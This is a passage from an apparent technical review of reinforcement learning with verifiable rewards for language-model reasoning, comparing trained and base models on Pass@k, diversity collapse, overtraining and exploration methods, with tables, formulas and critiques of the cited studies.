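| Best | Ordinary sampling | 0.565 | 0.666 | 0.760 |
| Best | Oracle | 0.760 | 0.832 | 0.901 |
| Last | Ordinary sampling | 0.547 | 0.648 | 0.737 |
| Last | Oracle | 0.730 | 0.814 | 0.878 |

The best-checkpoint results come from either Gemma or Qwen-2.5-0.5B, because the paper's captions disagree.

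At the best checkpoints, two different answers from the oracle were as successful as eight ordinary samples. Adjusting the temperature and filtering out unlikely tokens closed almost none of this gap. The oracle is impractical because estimating the answer probabilities itself requires many samples.

Repetition doesn't explain the whole decline late in training. Between the best and last checkpoints, Pass@8 fell by 2.3 percentage points both with ordinary sampling and with the oracle, which never repeats an answer. On some questions, the correct answer must therefore have dropped out of the model's eight most probable answers.

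## Do models trained by reinforcement learning solve fewer problems than their base models?

Trained models often solve fewer problems than their base models when both get hundreds of attempts per problem and training has made many passes over a small set of problems. With ten attempts or fewer, trained models usually do about as well or better. Some models trained to write programs stay ahead of their base models even with 1,024 attempts. Much of the dispute comes from comparing studies that differ in the number of attempts, the base model and the length of training.

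### Base models with many attempts

The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared published RLVR models with the models they were trained from. For mathematics, the starting models were base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AMC23 and AIME24, with 128 samples per problem on most of them and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME24.

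The trained models solved more problems with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens to hundreds of samples. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart with 128 samples. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics with images, although the starting models in those tests had already had instruction tuning or distillation (SFT on a stronger model's traces).

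Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, another trained model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had not. They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already produce, and adds no new ones. They also report that the trained model's responses are about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most predictable responses, which supports this conclusion, but they tested this on only two problems.

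A controlled experiment in the same paper suggests that the loss depends on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps are about 29 passes over the data.

| Checkpoint | Passes over the data | Omni-MATH test Pass@1 | Omni-MATH test Pass@256 | MATH500 Pass@1 | MATH500 Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
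| Base model | 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| Step 150 | 10 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| Step 300 | 19 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| Step 450 | 29 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

By step 150, the trained model had made most of its gain in Pass@1 on the Omni-MATH test and had lost less than a point of Pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, Pass@1 rose another 3.2 points while Pass@256 fell another 4.4. On MATH500, the trained model was still ahead of the base model at step 150, even with 256 samples.

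Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms in this setting, using the step-150 checkpoint for GRPO. All six trained models had a higher Pass@256 than the base model on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, and three scored slightly higher than it on the Omni-MATH test. These results don't fit the paper's statement that base models consistently surpass trained ones across all benchmarks.

Lower randomness in sampling explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. When they added a weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, Pass@1 hardly changed, but Pass@128 was much lower than without it. One would expect the opposite from Dang and colleagues' theorem, in which a KL penalty preserves the mix of correct traces, but a single run is little evidence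 against the theorem.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, clearly outperformed its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of samples, while a version trained with reinforcement learning did not. SFT on traces from a stronger model can therefore teach a model to solve problems that its base model could not.

### A test with up to ten attempts

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tried to replicate the diversity collapse that Dang and colleagues reported, and concluded that it did not occur consistently. They compared the Pass@$k$ of four models with that of their starting models at $k = 1$, 5 and 10. The table shows the changes in Pass@1 and Pass@10, in percentage points.

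| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | +1.5 / +1.5 | −1.0 / +1.4 | −0.9 / +0.4 |
| DeepScaleR | +9.0 / +0.2 | +4.4 / +2.2 | +6.1 / −1.7 |
| II-Thought | +2.5 / −3.6 | +0.8 / +1.2 | +6.3 / +0.2 |
| S1.1-7B | +5.7 / +13.5 | +11.9 / +10.4 | +5.8 / +9.7 |

All the large gains in Pass@10 came from S1.1-7B, which was trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces, not by reinforcement learning. Its results agree with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation. They don't rule out a collapse during SFT, because Dang and colleagues saw Pass@k rise and then fall, and comparing only the start and end of training can miss that.

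In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results for three models trained with reinforcement learning, Pass@10 rose in seven of nine comparisons. In the other two, DeepScaleR on AMC23 and II-Thought on AIME 2024, Pass@10 fell although Pass@1 rose, which contradicts their statement that Pass@k fell only alongside Pass@1. Averaged over the nine comparisons, Pass@1 rose by 3.2 points, Pass@5 did not change, and Pass@10 rose by 0.2. One would expect the gain to nearly disappear like this if the starting models overtook the trained ones at larger $k$.

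The individual changes are too noisy to support either side. One problem accounts for 3.3 points on AIME and 2.5 on AMC23, so the largest fall in Pass@10 amounts to about one problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found no significant gain in accuracy for Open-RS3, so its training may have changed the model too little to test for collapse. Because they considered at most ten attempts per problem, their results can't contradict a claim about hundreds of attempts.

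Other positive results have the same limit. *Table-R1* (2025) reports that RLVR raised Pass@k on questions about tables for every $k$ tested, but the largest $k$ was 32.

### Counting only correct reasoning

With many attempts, a model can get credit for guessing. On AIME, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows how much weight Pass@k gives to rare successes. It defines Cover@$\tau$ as the share of problems on which at least a fraction $\tau$ of a model's samples are correct. Pass@k is then a weighted average of these shares:

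$$\text{Pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

For $k = 256$, values of $\tau$ below 1% carry 92% of the weight. Pass@256 therefore depends almost entirely on whether a problem's success rate is above a very low level, and hardly reflects how reliably the model solves it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses guessing with a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K. It uses the same formula as Pass@k but counts a sample as a success only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. If 8 of 1,024 samples for a problem have the right answer but only 2 of those have sound reasoning, Pass@256 is 0.90 and CoT-Pass@256 is 0.44.

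They compared the Qwen2.5-32B base model with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter model checked each trace several times. On final answers alone, the base model caught up with the trained one and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. Measured by CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 for every $K$ up to 1,024. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training brought no improvement on Minerva Math, which contains many physics questions unlike the training problems.

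It is still unclear whether the base model solves its extra AIME problems by reasoning or by guessing. Yue and colleagues inspected traces by hand and found that the base model's rare successes usually included valid reasoning. This was true for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved and for five of six AIME24 problems, with a seventh too ambiguous to count. But they had first removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could sometimes guess the answers without reasoning, so their check doesn't measure how much guessing raises the score on the full benchmark. On the remaining 18 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model still overtook its trained version.

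The automatic judge used by Wen and colleagues covers far more traces, but it could reject valid reasoning more often when the writing is disorganised. This would penalise base models, which tend to write less orderly solutions. Wen and colleagues inspected some disputed cases by hand and agreed with the judge, but they acknowledge that relying on it is a key limitation.

#### Can a reward for the answer improve the reasoning?

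Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO can favour correct reasoning even though it rewards only the answer. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the probability that incorrect reasoning does, and $p_c$ the share of traces with correct reasoning. The average reward is $\mu = p_c\alpha + (1-p_c)\beta$. If the group of rollouts is large, the expected advantages are

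$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

for correct and incorrect reasoning, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. With $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $p_c = 0.2$, the average reward is 0.26 and the advantages are +1.46 and −0.36. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common whenever $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$.

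The theorem explains why accuracy improves, but it doesn't settle the dispute about coverage. It assumes groups large enough to include both kinds of reasoning, whereas the dispute is about problems where correct traces almost never appear among 8 or 16 rollouts. It also doesn't cover problems outside the training set.

In practice, the reward leaves many reasoning errors uncorrected. When Wen and colleagues (2026) repeated the DAPO training for the final version of their paper, the model learned to answer most training questions correctly nearly every time. Yet on the median question, the judge found correct reasoning in only about 70% of the responses with correct answers. GRPO can't correct the remaining errors when every answer in a group is correct, because such a group produces no update. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 paper that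 cites the original preprint, makes a similar objection in its title.

#### Programming

The final version contains stronger evidence that training can make more problems solvable. It's very hard to pass a set of unit tests by guessing, so Wen and colleagues accept ordinary Pass@K for programming. They compared AceReason-Nemotron-7B with its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on six versions of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. With up to 1,024 samples per problem, the trained model was clearly ahead on most versions. Skywork-OR1, another model trained with reinforcement learning, also stayed ahead of this starting model on the one version they report. At large $K$, the two differed only on the medium and hard problems.

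This contradicts Yue and colleagues' claim as a general rule. They tested DeepCoder-14B, which also started from a distilled DeepSeek model, on LiveCodeBench and found that its starting model overtook it. Neither a difference between mathematics and programming nor the use of a distilled model can explain the disagreement. The models differ in size and training recipe, and either might matter.

### Prolonged training and overtraining

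*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the earlier negative results to training that was too short and too narrow. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), *ProRL* argues that prolonged training across diverse domains makes more problems solvable. Wen and colleagues say that *ProRL* found new patterns of reasoning after training but also acknowledged some loss in Pass@K. *ProRL* is therefore evidence that longer training can help on some tasks, but it doesn't show that longer training prevents losses on all tasks.

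More recently, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about training length in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average Pass@1 on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising over the same period, from 69% to 77%.

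Their explanation is that most updates go to problems that the model can already solve within 256 attempts. If $p$ is the success rate on a problem, a small increase in $p$ raises Pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

For $k = 256$, this rate is 256 at $p = 0$, about 20 at $p = 1\%$, and practically zero at $p = 1/8$. Training typically uses eight rollouts per problem. If one of them is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and Pass@256 is already

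$$1 - (7/8)^{256} \approx 1 - 10^{-15}$$

Further training on such a problem can make the model solve it more reliably, but can't noticeably raise its Pass@256. The training can still concentrate probability on the traces the model samples most often, which may make other problems harder to solve. Yuan and colleagues call this overtraining.

However, a problem can have a success in eight rollouts even if its success rate is far below 1/8. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 4% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success, and Pass@256 is only 72%. The argument still holds for most problems with a success. When all eight rollouts fail, we can't distinguish an unsolvable problem from a rarely solved one, because this happens 87% of the time even for a problem with a Pass@256 of 99%.

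#### Problems gained and lost

Yuan and colleagues use this account to challenge the conclusion that RLVR adds no new abilities. Average Pass@256 could fall even if the trained model solves some new problems, as long as it stops solving a larger number of others. To test this, they drew 256 samples for each of 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

| | Before training | After epoch 20 |
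|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 711 | 597 |
| Never solved before training, solved now | | 38 |
| Solved before training, never solved now | | 152 |

The net loss of 114 problems is strong evidence that coverage shrank, because gains and losses would have been about equal on average if training had changed nothing. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five correct samples before training.

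The evidence for new abilities is much weaker. After two epochs, the model solved 70 of the 265 problems that the base model had never solved, but it solved 43 of those only once. If a problem's success rate stays the same, a single success across two sets of 256 samples is equally likely to fall in either set, and five successes would all fall in the later set about 3% of the time. Only three problems reached five successes after two epochs. With hundreds of problems tested, a few such cases could be due to chance.

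#### Training only on unsolved problems

To test their explanation more directly, Yuan and colleagues trained separate models on problems with zero, one, four or eight correct rollouts out of eight. Training only on problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower it, with larger drops at higher success rates.

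When all eight rollouts are wrong, there is no correct trace to reinforce. Ordinary GRPO would get no learning signal from the group, but Yuan and colleagues used a version of REINFORCE that gives wrong traces a reward of −1. This reward makes the sampled wrong traces less likely and shifts their probability to other traces. When all eight are correct, training only makes the sampled traces more likely. The experiment therefore varies both the difficulty of the problems and the direction of the updates, so it can't show which caused the difference.

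#### Bayesian Boundary Gating

Training only on groups without successes would discard most of the signal that improves Pass@1. Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, instead gives each problem a weight based on how much Pass@k could still rise. It starts from the assumption that all success rates are equally likely and updates this after seeing $m$ correct rollouts out of $n$. The weight is the expected value of $k(1-p)^{k-1}$:

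$$u(m; n, k) = k \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{n-m+j}{n+1+j}$$

The experiments use $n = 8$ and $k = 16$, which gives problems with zero, one, two and three successes weights of 6.0, 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19. The method skips problems with four or more successes. It also gives correct traces less weight than wrong ones, as in the weighted REINFORCE baseline in the table below. Each cell shows Pass@1 and Pass@256.

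| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
| Weighted REINFORCE, 20 epochs | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| The same, stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| The same, skipping problems with 6 or more successes | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

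BBG kept most of the gain in Pass@1 without lowering Pass@256. Pass@256 did not clearly exceed the base model's except on AIME 2025, where the ten-point gain amounts to three problems. On the other two benchmarks, simply stopping training after five epochs avoided much of the drop in Pass@256, which supports the view that late training causes much of it.

Yuan and colleagues trained each model once, on a single dataset, so small differences between the methods mean little. The results also depend on which answers the scoring rule accepts. The base model solved 78.5% of OlympiadBench problems in the table, but only 71% in the count of gained and lost problems. The table's scoring rule accepts an answer from any box in the response, and a stricter rule in the count might explain the gap. Accepting any box raised the base model's scores on all benchmarks, so some of the apparent gain from short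 RLVR runs comes from learning to present answers in the expected format.

### Which findings conflict?

| Comparison | Starting model | Largest $k$ | Ahead at the largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, published mathematics models | Base, 7 to 32 billion parameters | 128 to 1,024 | Starting model |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, reinforcement learning only | Distilled, 1.5 billion | 10 | Neither clearly |
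| Wen and colleagues, AIME with checked reasoning | Base, 32 billion | 1,024 | Trained model |
| Wen and colleagues, programming | Distilled, 7 billion | 1,024 | Trained model on most versions |
| Yuan and colleagues, ordinary training for 20 epochs | Base, 7 billion | 256 | Starting model |

Hochlehnert and colleagues drew fewer samples per problem than base models need to overtake trained models, so their results are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues. The trained models' lead on AIME when reasoning is checked is also compatible with the base model's lead when only final answers are scored, because a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning counts only in the second score.

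Whether a base model overtakes its trained version depends mainly on what training does to the hardest problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the base model must overtake if the loss reaches a range of hard problems that it covers finely enough, and need not otherwise. On this reading, the results of Yue and colleagues and of *ProRL* are two cases of the same rule.

A simple example shows how two similar training runs could produce opposite results. Suppose a base model solves each of 90% of the problems with probability 0.2 and each of the remaining 10% with probability 0.01. Training raises the first probability to 0.6 in both runs.

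| | Success rate on the hardest 10% | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 18% | 99.2% |
| Training run A | 0.1% | 54% | 92.3% |
| Training run B | 2% | 54% | 99.9% |

The two runs are indistinguishable at Pass@1, but only run A solves fewer problems than the base model. Run A would still solve nearly all of the hard problems with 10,000 attempts, so "unsolvable" in these studies means unsolved within a particular number of attempts.

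Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR can add solutions that the base model lacks. Zhou argues that without outside exploration, RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already has. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a more moderate consensus, in which training sharpens behaviour where the base model already succeeds but may produce new behaviour near the limit of its ability. Whether the base model completely lacked a solution has no practical answer, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. Either way, the programming results show that training can increase the number of problems a model solves within 1,024 attempts.

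Studies disagree about the effect of longer training, possibly because they lengthen it in different ways. Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues made 20 to 29 passes over a few thousand mathematics problems, while the case for prolonged training is based on problems from many domains. More steps on new problems and more passes over old ones could have opposite effects on Pass@k. An experiment that kept the number of steps fixed and varied only the number of different problems would help separate these effects.

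## How does low diversity affect exploration in further training?

Reinforcement learning compares a model's own rollouts, so it makes little progress when they are nearly all alike. Training can also reduce the variety of answers to questions the model has never solved, which makes a first success less likely. In some long runs, accuracy eventually collapses, but it is unclear whether the loss of diversity is the cause.

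### Groups without a learning signal

GRPO gets no signal from the reward when all rollouts for a question are right or all are wrong. With a success rate of $p$ and $G$ rollouts per group, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For groups of eight, this gives:

| Success rate | All wrong | Mixed | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 33.7% | almost 0 |
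| 0.99 | almost 0 | 7.7% | 92.3% |

Concentration pushes success rates towards 0 and 1, where mixed groups are rare. Suppose one model solves each question 50% of the time, while another solves half of the questions 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but about 99% of the first model's groups are mixed, compared with 8% of the second's. The second model needs roughly 13 times as many rollouts to get the same number of mixed groups.

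Even a mixed group gives no information about methods that don't appear in it. Over 20 passes with eight rollouts each, a model samples 160 traces per question. A correct method with a constant probability of 1% per trace has an 80% chance of appearing at least once. If SFT has reduced that probability to 0.1%, the chance is 15%.

### Starting from an early, late or averaged checkpoint

If variety provides a useful training signal, reinforcement learning should work better from a more varied model. Dang and colleagues tested this by running GRPO on Gemma-2-2B with GSM8K questions and on Qwen-2.5-0.5B with MATH questions. They started from the last SFT checkpoint, from an earlier one with the highest Pass@4, and from a WiSE-FT model, which averages the weights of the last checkpoint and one from early in SFT.

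Pass@1 improved slowly when further training started from the last checkpoint. Starting from the early checkpoint worked better, but starting from the WiSE-FT model led to a higher Pass@1 than either, with less data.

Part of this advantage may again come from WiSE-FT's higher starting accuracy. The comparison between the early and last checkpoints is more informative because the early one did better despite starting with lower accuracy. However, the reinforcement learning questions were rephrased problems from the same collection as the SFT data, so the last checkpoint may already have learned many of the answers. This would produce groups that are all correct, and new questions might then have helped as much as a more varied starting model.

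Later training can still reduce the diversity of a model's reasoning. When Dang and colleagues continued training several Qwen checkpoints with PPO, Pass@1 kept improving, but Pass@k sometimes fell for larger $k$.

### How training on solved questions affects unsolved ones

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, treat a training run as a series of samples. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH and on a harder set of 3,840 questions from the DAPO dataset. Throughout training, they counted how many training questions the model had solved at least once and compared this with how many the base model solved in the same number of samples. The model in training was ahead at first, but the base model eventually overtook it.

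This is surprising because a question with no correct rollouts produces no reward signal. If training on one question didn't affect others, the model would answer every unsolved question exactly as the base model does, and the two counts would be equal on average. The eventual deficit must therefore come from training on other questions, an effect Song and colleagues call the transfer of diversity degradation.

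Even a small transfer between questions can matter. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, and training on other questions lowers this to 0.2%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 200 rollouts on that question then falls from 87% to 33%.

By the same reasoning, the early lead must also come from transfer, but here the transfer is useful. Song and colleagues attribute the lead to fast convergence on easy questions, but a model can't solve more questions by becoming more reliable on those it has already solved.

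They also found that the trained models gave fewer different answers to the questions they failed to solve than the base models gave to theirs. This supports their explanation, but the two sets of unsolved questions were not the same, so comparing answers to identical questions would be a cleaner test.

### Bonuses for rare answers

A standard way to encourage exploration is to give a bonus for actions the model has rarely tried. This doesn't work for whole traces, because almost every long trace is new. Final answers repeat much more often. Even with many samples, the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, so a program can easily count them. Song and colleagues add a bonus based on the number of times $N(x,a)$ that the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$:

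$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

The bonus affects only the reasoning tokens, a restriction meant to stop the model from earning it by attaching a new answer to the same reasoning.

Their analysis of a simplified bandit shows when counting answers helps. Suppose there are 1,000 traces with 50 different answers, and only one trace is correct. Finding it by trying traces in random order takes about 500 attempts on average. If trying one trace let the learner recognise every other trace with the same answer, it would need at most 50 attempts. Without this generalisation, counting answers gives no advantage in the worst case. Language models presumably fall between these two cases.

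With the plain bonus, the models solved more training questions but did not consistently do better on tests. Song and colleagues suggest that the bonus encourages the model to revisit answers already known to be wrong, so they subtract a constant from it. With a constant of 0.5, an answer that has appeared once gets +0.5 and one that has appeared 25 times gets −0.3, before scaling. The adjusted bonus also provides a training signal when every rollout is wrong. When every rollout is correct, they turn the bonus off because it would penalise the correct answer for being common.

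An answer that is rare over the whole run can still appear in every rollout of a group. To encourage variety within each group, they also tested a batch penalty, which subtracts $1/n$ from a rollout's score for each other rollout in its group of $n$ that gives the same answer. If five of eight rollouts agree, each of the five gets −0.5. This penalty has the opposite weakness, because a model could avoid it by giving the same eight distinct wrong answers in every epoch.

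The table shows Pass@1 and Pass@32 at the end of training, averaged over three runs and over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The last column is the highest Pass@32 that plain GRPO reached at any checkpoint.

| Model and training data | GRPO | Bonus minus constant | Batch penalty | GRPO's best Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 21.5 / 39.5 | 22.8 / 41.7 | 23.8 / 42.6 | 46.5 |
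| Llama, DAPO | 19.6 / 36.2 | 24.2 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 41.0 | 47.4 |
| Qwen, MATH | 38.1 / 59.3 | 39.1 / 57.8 | 38.2 / 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 39.9 / 58.0 | 41.9 / 58.9 | 41.2 / 59.4 | 62.7 |

The bonus raised final Pass@1 in all four settings, and the batch penalty raised final Pass@32 by 1.4 to 4.8 points. But plain GRPO had reached a higher Pass@32 earlier in training than GRPO with the batch penalty reached at the end. The penalty reduced the late decline in Pass@32 but did not prevent it, so a developer who cares mainly about Pass@32 could do better by stopping plain GRPO early.

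### Late collapse in accuracy

In the studies so far, Pass@1 usually kept rising or fell only slightly as diversity declined. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) study a more drastic failure, in which accuracy improves for a while and then drops abruptly. They observed it in Qwen and Phi models and with several algorithms, including GRPO with a KL penalty, and argue that the model collapses because it has lost too many strategies.

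They define a strategy by how traces respond to training. Let $U_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of trace $i$ with respect to the model's weights. A small update on trace $j$ with advantage $A_j$ changes the log-probability of trace $i$ by about

$$\eta A_j K_{ij}, \qquad K_{ij} = U_i^\top U_j$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $K_{ij}$ is positive, reinforcing one trace makes the other more likely. Two traces belong to the same strategy if $K_{ij}$ is positive, if updates on any other sampled trace affect both in nearly the same way, and if they share the same set of similar traces. In the problem about Henry's cookies, for example, working backwards would be a separate strategy if reinforcing one such trace made other backward solutions more likely but not those that use an equation.

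To check whether these groups match recognisable methods, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro sort correct MATH-500 solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by method. Updates on one solution had a much more positive effect on solutions that used the same method than on those that used different ones. But solutions that use the same method also tend to share wording, which could explain part of the pattern.

#### The claimed conflict

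Huang and colleagues present two theorems. According to Theorem 1, if accuracy stays above zero and below 100%, GRPO eventually gives almost all the probability for a question to one strategy. Theorem 2 gives a minimum number of usable strategies for a test set of $N$ questions:

$$|\mathcal{S}| \geq \frac{2\rho}{(1+\rho)^2}\, m\, N^{P-\gamma}$$

up to a factor close to 1. Here $P$ is the accuracy, $m$ is the smallest number of strategies the model has for any question at the start, and $\rho$ is the lowest initial probability of any strategy. The term $\gamma$ is the chance that a strategy for one question also produces the correct answer to another. They conclude that training removes strategies until the model falls below this minimum, and accuracy then has to drop.

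But Theorem 1 concerns the strategies for one question, while the minimum applies to the whole test set. Suppose the test set has 500 questions, each with four equally likely strategies at the start, accuracy is 80%, and $\gamma$ is zero. The minimum is then about 185 strategies. A model that has concentrated completely on one strategy per question still has 500, which is above the minimum.

The proofs also make incompatible assumptions about the speed of training. The factor $m$ in the minimum comes from assuming that the policy has barely moved, so each question keeps most of its original strategies. In the proof of Theorem 1, however, the policy concentrates on one strategy within the same period. That proof lets probabilities change by a relative amount of order $\eta L^2$ per training step, where $L$ is the length of a trace, while the proof of Theorem 2 uses a relative change of order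 $\eta$. For traces of 1,000 tokens, the two rates differ by a factor of a million.

Theorem 1 also assumes that no two strategies have the same average advantage. Under GRPO with rewards of 0 and 1, two strategies that always lead to the correct answer have the same advantage. The proof therefore does not cover equally correct traces, which Dang and colleagues address in their bandit theorems.

Huang and colleagues found that all the models they tested, which had 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, met the minimum, so their experiment also doesn't show whether falling below it causes collapse. To test this, they would need to check whether a model falls below the minimum just before its accuracy drops.

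#### The warning index

Tracking strategies during training would be expensive, so Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). For each of the $G$ rollouts, they compute the gradient $v_i$ of its log-probability with respect to the model's raw token scores. The index is

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\|\sum_i v_i\right\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}$$

The index is 1 if the gradients are perpendicular and $G$ if they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the average for models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, the index passed this threshold early in training, then rose sharply around the time accuracy collapsed.

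With 16 rollouts and gradients of equal length, an index of 1.013 corresponds to an average cosine similarity below 0.001. Crossing the threshold therefore shows a small change from the starting model and is not evidence that one strategy has taken over. It also gives little indication of when accuracy will drop. Judging the threshold's value as a warning would require knowing how often runs that never collapse also cross it.

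#### Mesh Learning

Huang and colleagues propose Mesh Learning to keep several strategies in use. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each question, without calculations or answers. The model being trained then generates a separate set of rollouts for each description. At test time, it has to propose a method itself.

A regularization term also keeps any strategy from growing much faster than the others. For each strategy, it uses the increase in the average log-probability of correct traces since the start of training. A softmax converts these increases into shares that sum to 1, and the term penalizes their distance from an even split. If one of two strategies has gained 2 and the other 0, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12, so the penalty pushes the first down and the second up. If both have gained 2, the penalty has no effect.

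The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B, averaged over four attempts per problem. "Best existing method" means the highest score among GRPO, two GRPO variants, and GRPO with a KL or similar penalty, all without the descriptions.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with descriptions | Best existing method | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 13.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
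| AIME 2025 | 21.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 48.3 |
| MATH-500 | 62.5 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 84.3 | 86.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 13.7 | 38.9 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 47.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained less, improving by 1.6 to 3.4 points over the best existing method. Phi-4-mini-reasoning gained 3.3 to 11.5 points over the better of GRPO and DAPO. Two models gained about four points on programming problems. For Qwen3-4B, the lead on AIME 2026 grew to 32.6 points at Pass@128, as expected if the model had kept more varied solutions.

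Method descriptions alone brought little or no improvement, so the regularization term seems essential. The exact size of the gains is less certain. The 13.4-point lead on AIME 2026 amounts to 16 more correct attempts out of 120. On GPQA, the untrained model scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, so part of every method's gain there probably comes from the model learning to format its answers correctly.

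#### Does concentration cause the collapse?

The best evidence for a causal link is that Mesh Learning kept the index low and accuracy stable. But its regularization term can also change the model when all rollouts are correct and GRPO provides no signal, which might stabilise training in some way other than by preserving strategies.

Concentration alone does not seem to be enough to cause a collapse. Zhou and Li's GRPO model kept improving on Countdown while it lost solutions, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved ModeBench's graph problems reliably while mostly repeating one answer to each. Huang and colleagues treat GPQA as an exception where concentration need not lower accuracy. They say this is because GPQA has four answer options, which makes $\gamma$ close to 1, so Theorem 2's conditions aren't met. The exception would be just as easy to explain if concentration didn't cause the collapse at all.

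The loss of diversity and the collapse in accuracy could have a common cause. Overly large updates, for example, might concentrate the policy on a few traces and also damage its ability to write correct ones. The collapse could even cause a sharp rise in the index, if the failing model writes the same broken text in every rollout. To separate these explanations, researchers could use SFT to narrow a model to one method per question, then test whether it collapses sooner during reinforcement learning. They could also lower the learning rate and see whether accuracy stays stable even as the strategies disappear.

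### Exploration beyond the base model's likely traces

Solving a question that the base model failed does not prove that training found something new. Song and colleagues collected 996 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had failed in all 512 attempts. With either the bonus or the batch penalty, the model solved more of these during training than with plain GRPO. But a model that solves a question 0.1% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 512 attempts, so the base model could probably have solved some of these questions with more attempts.

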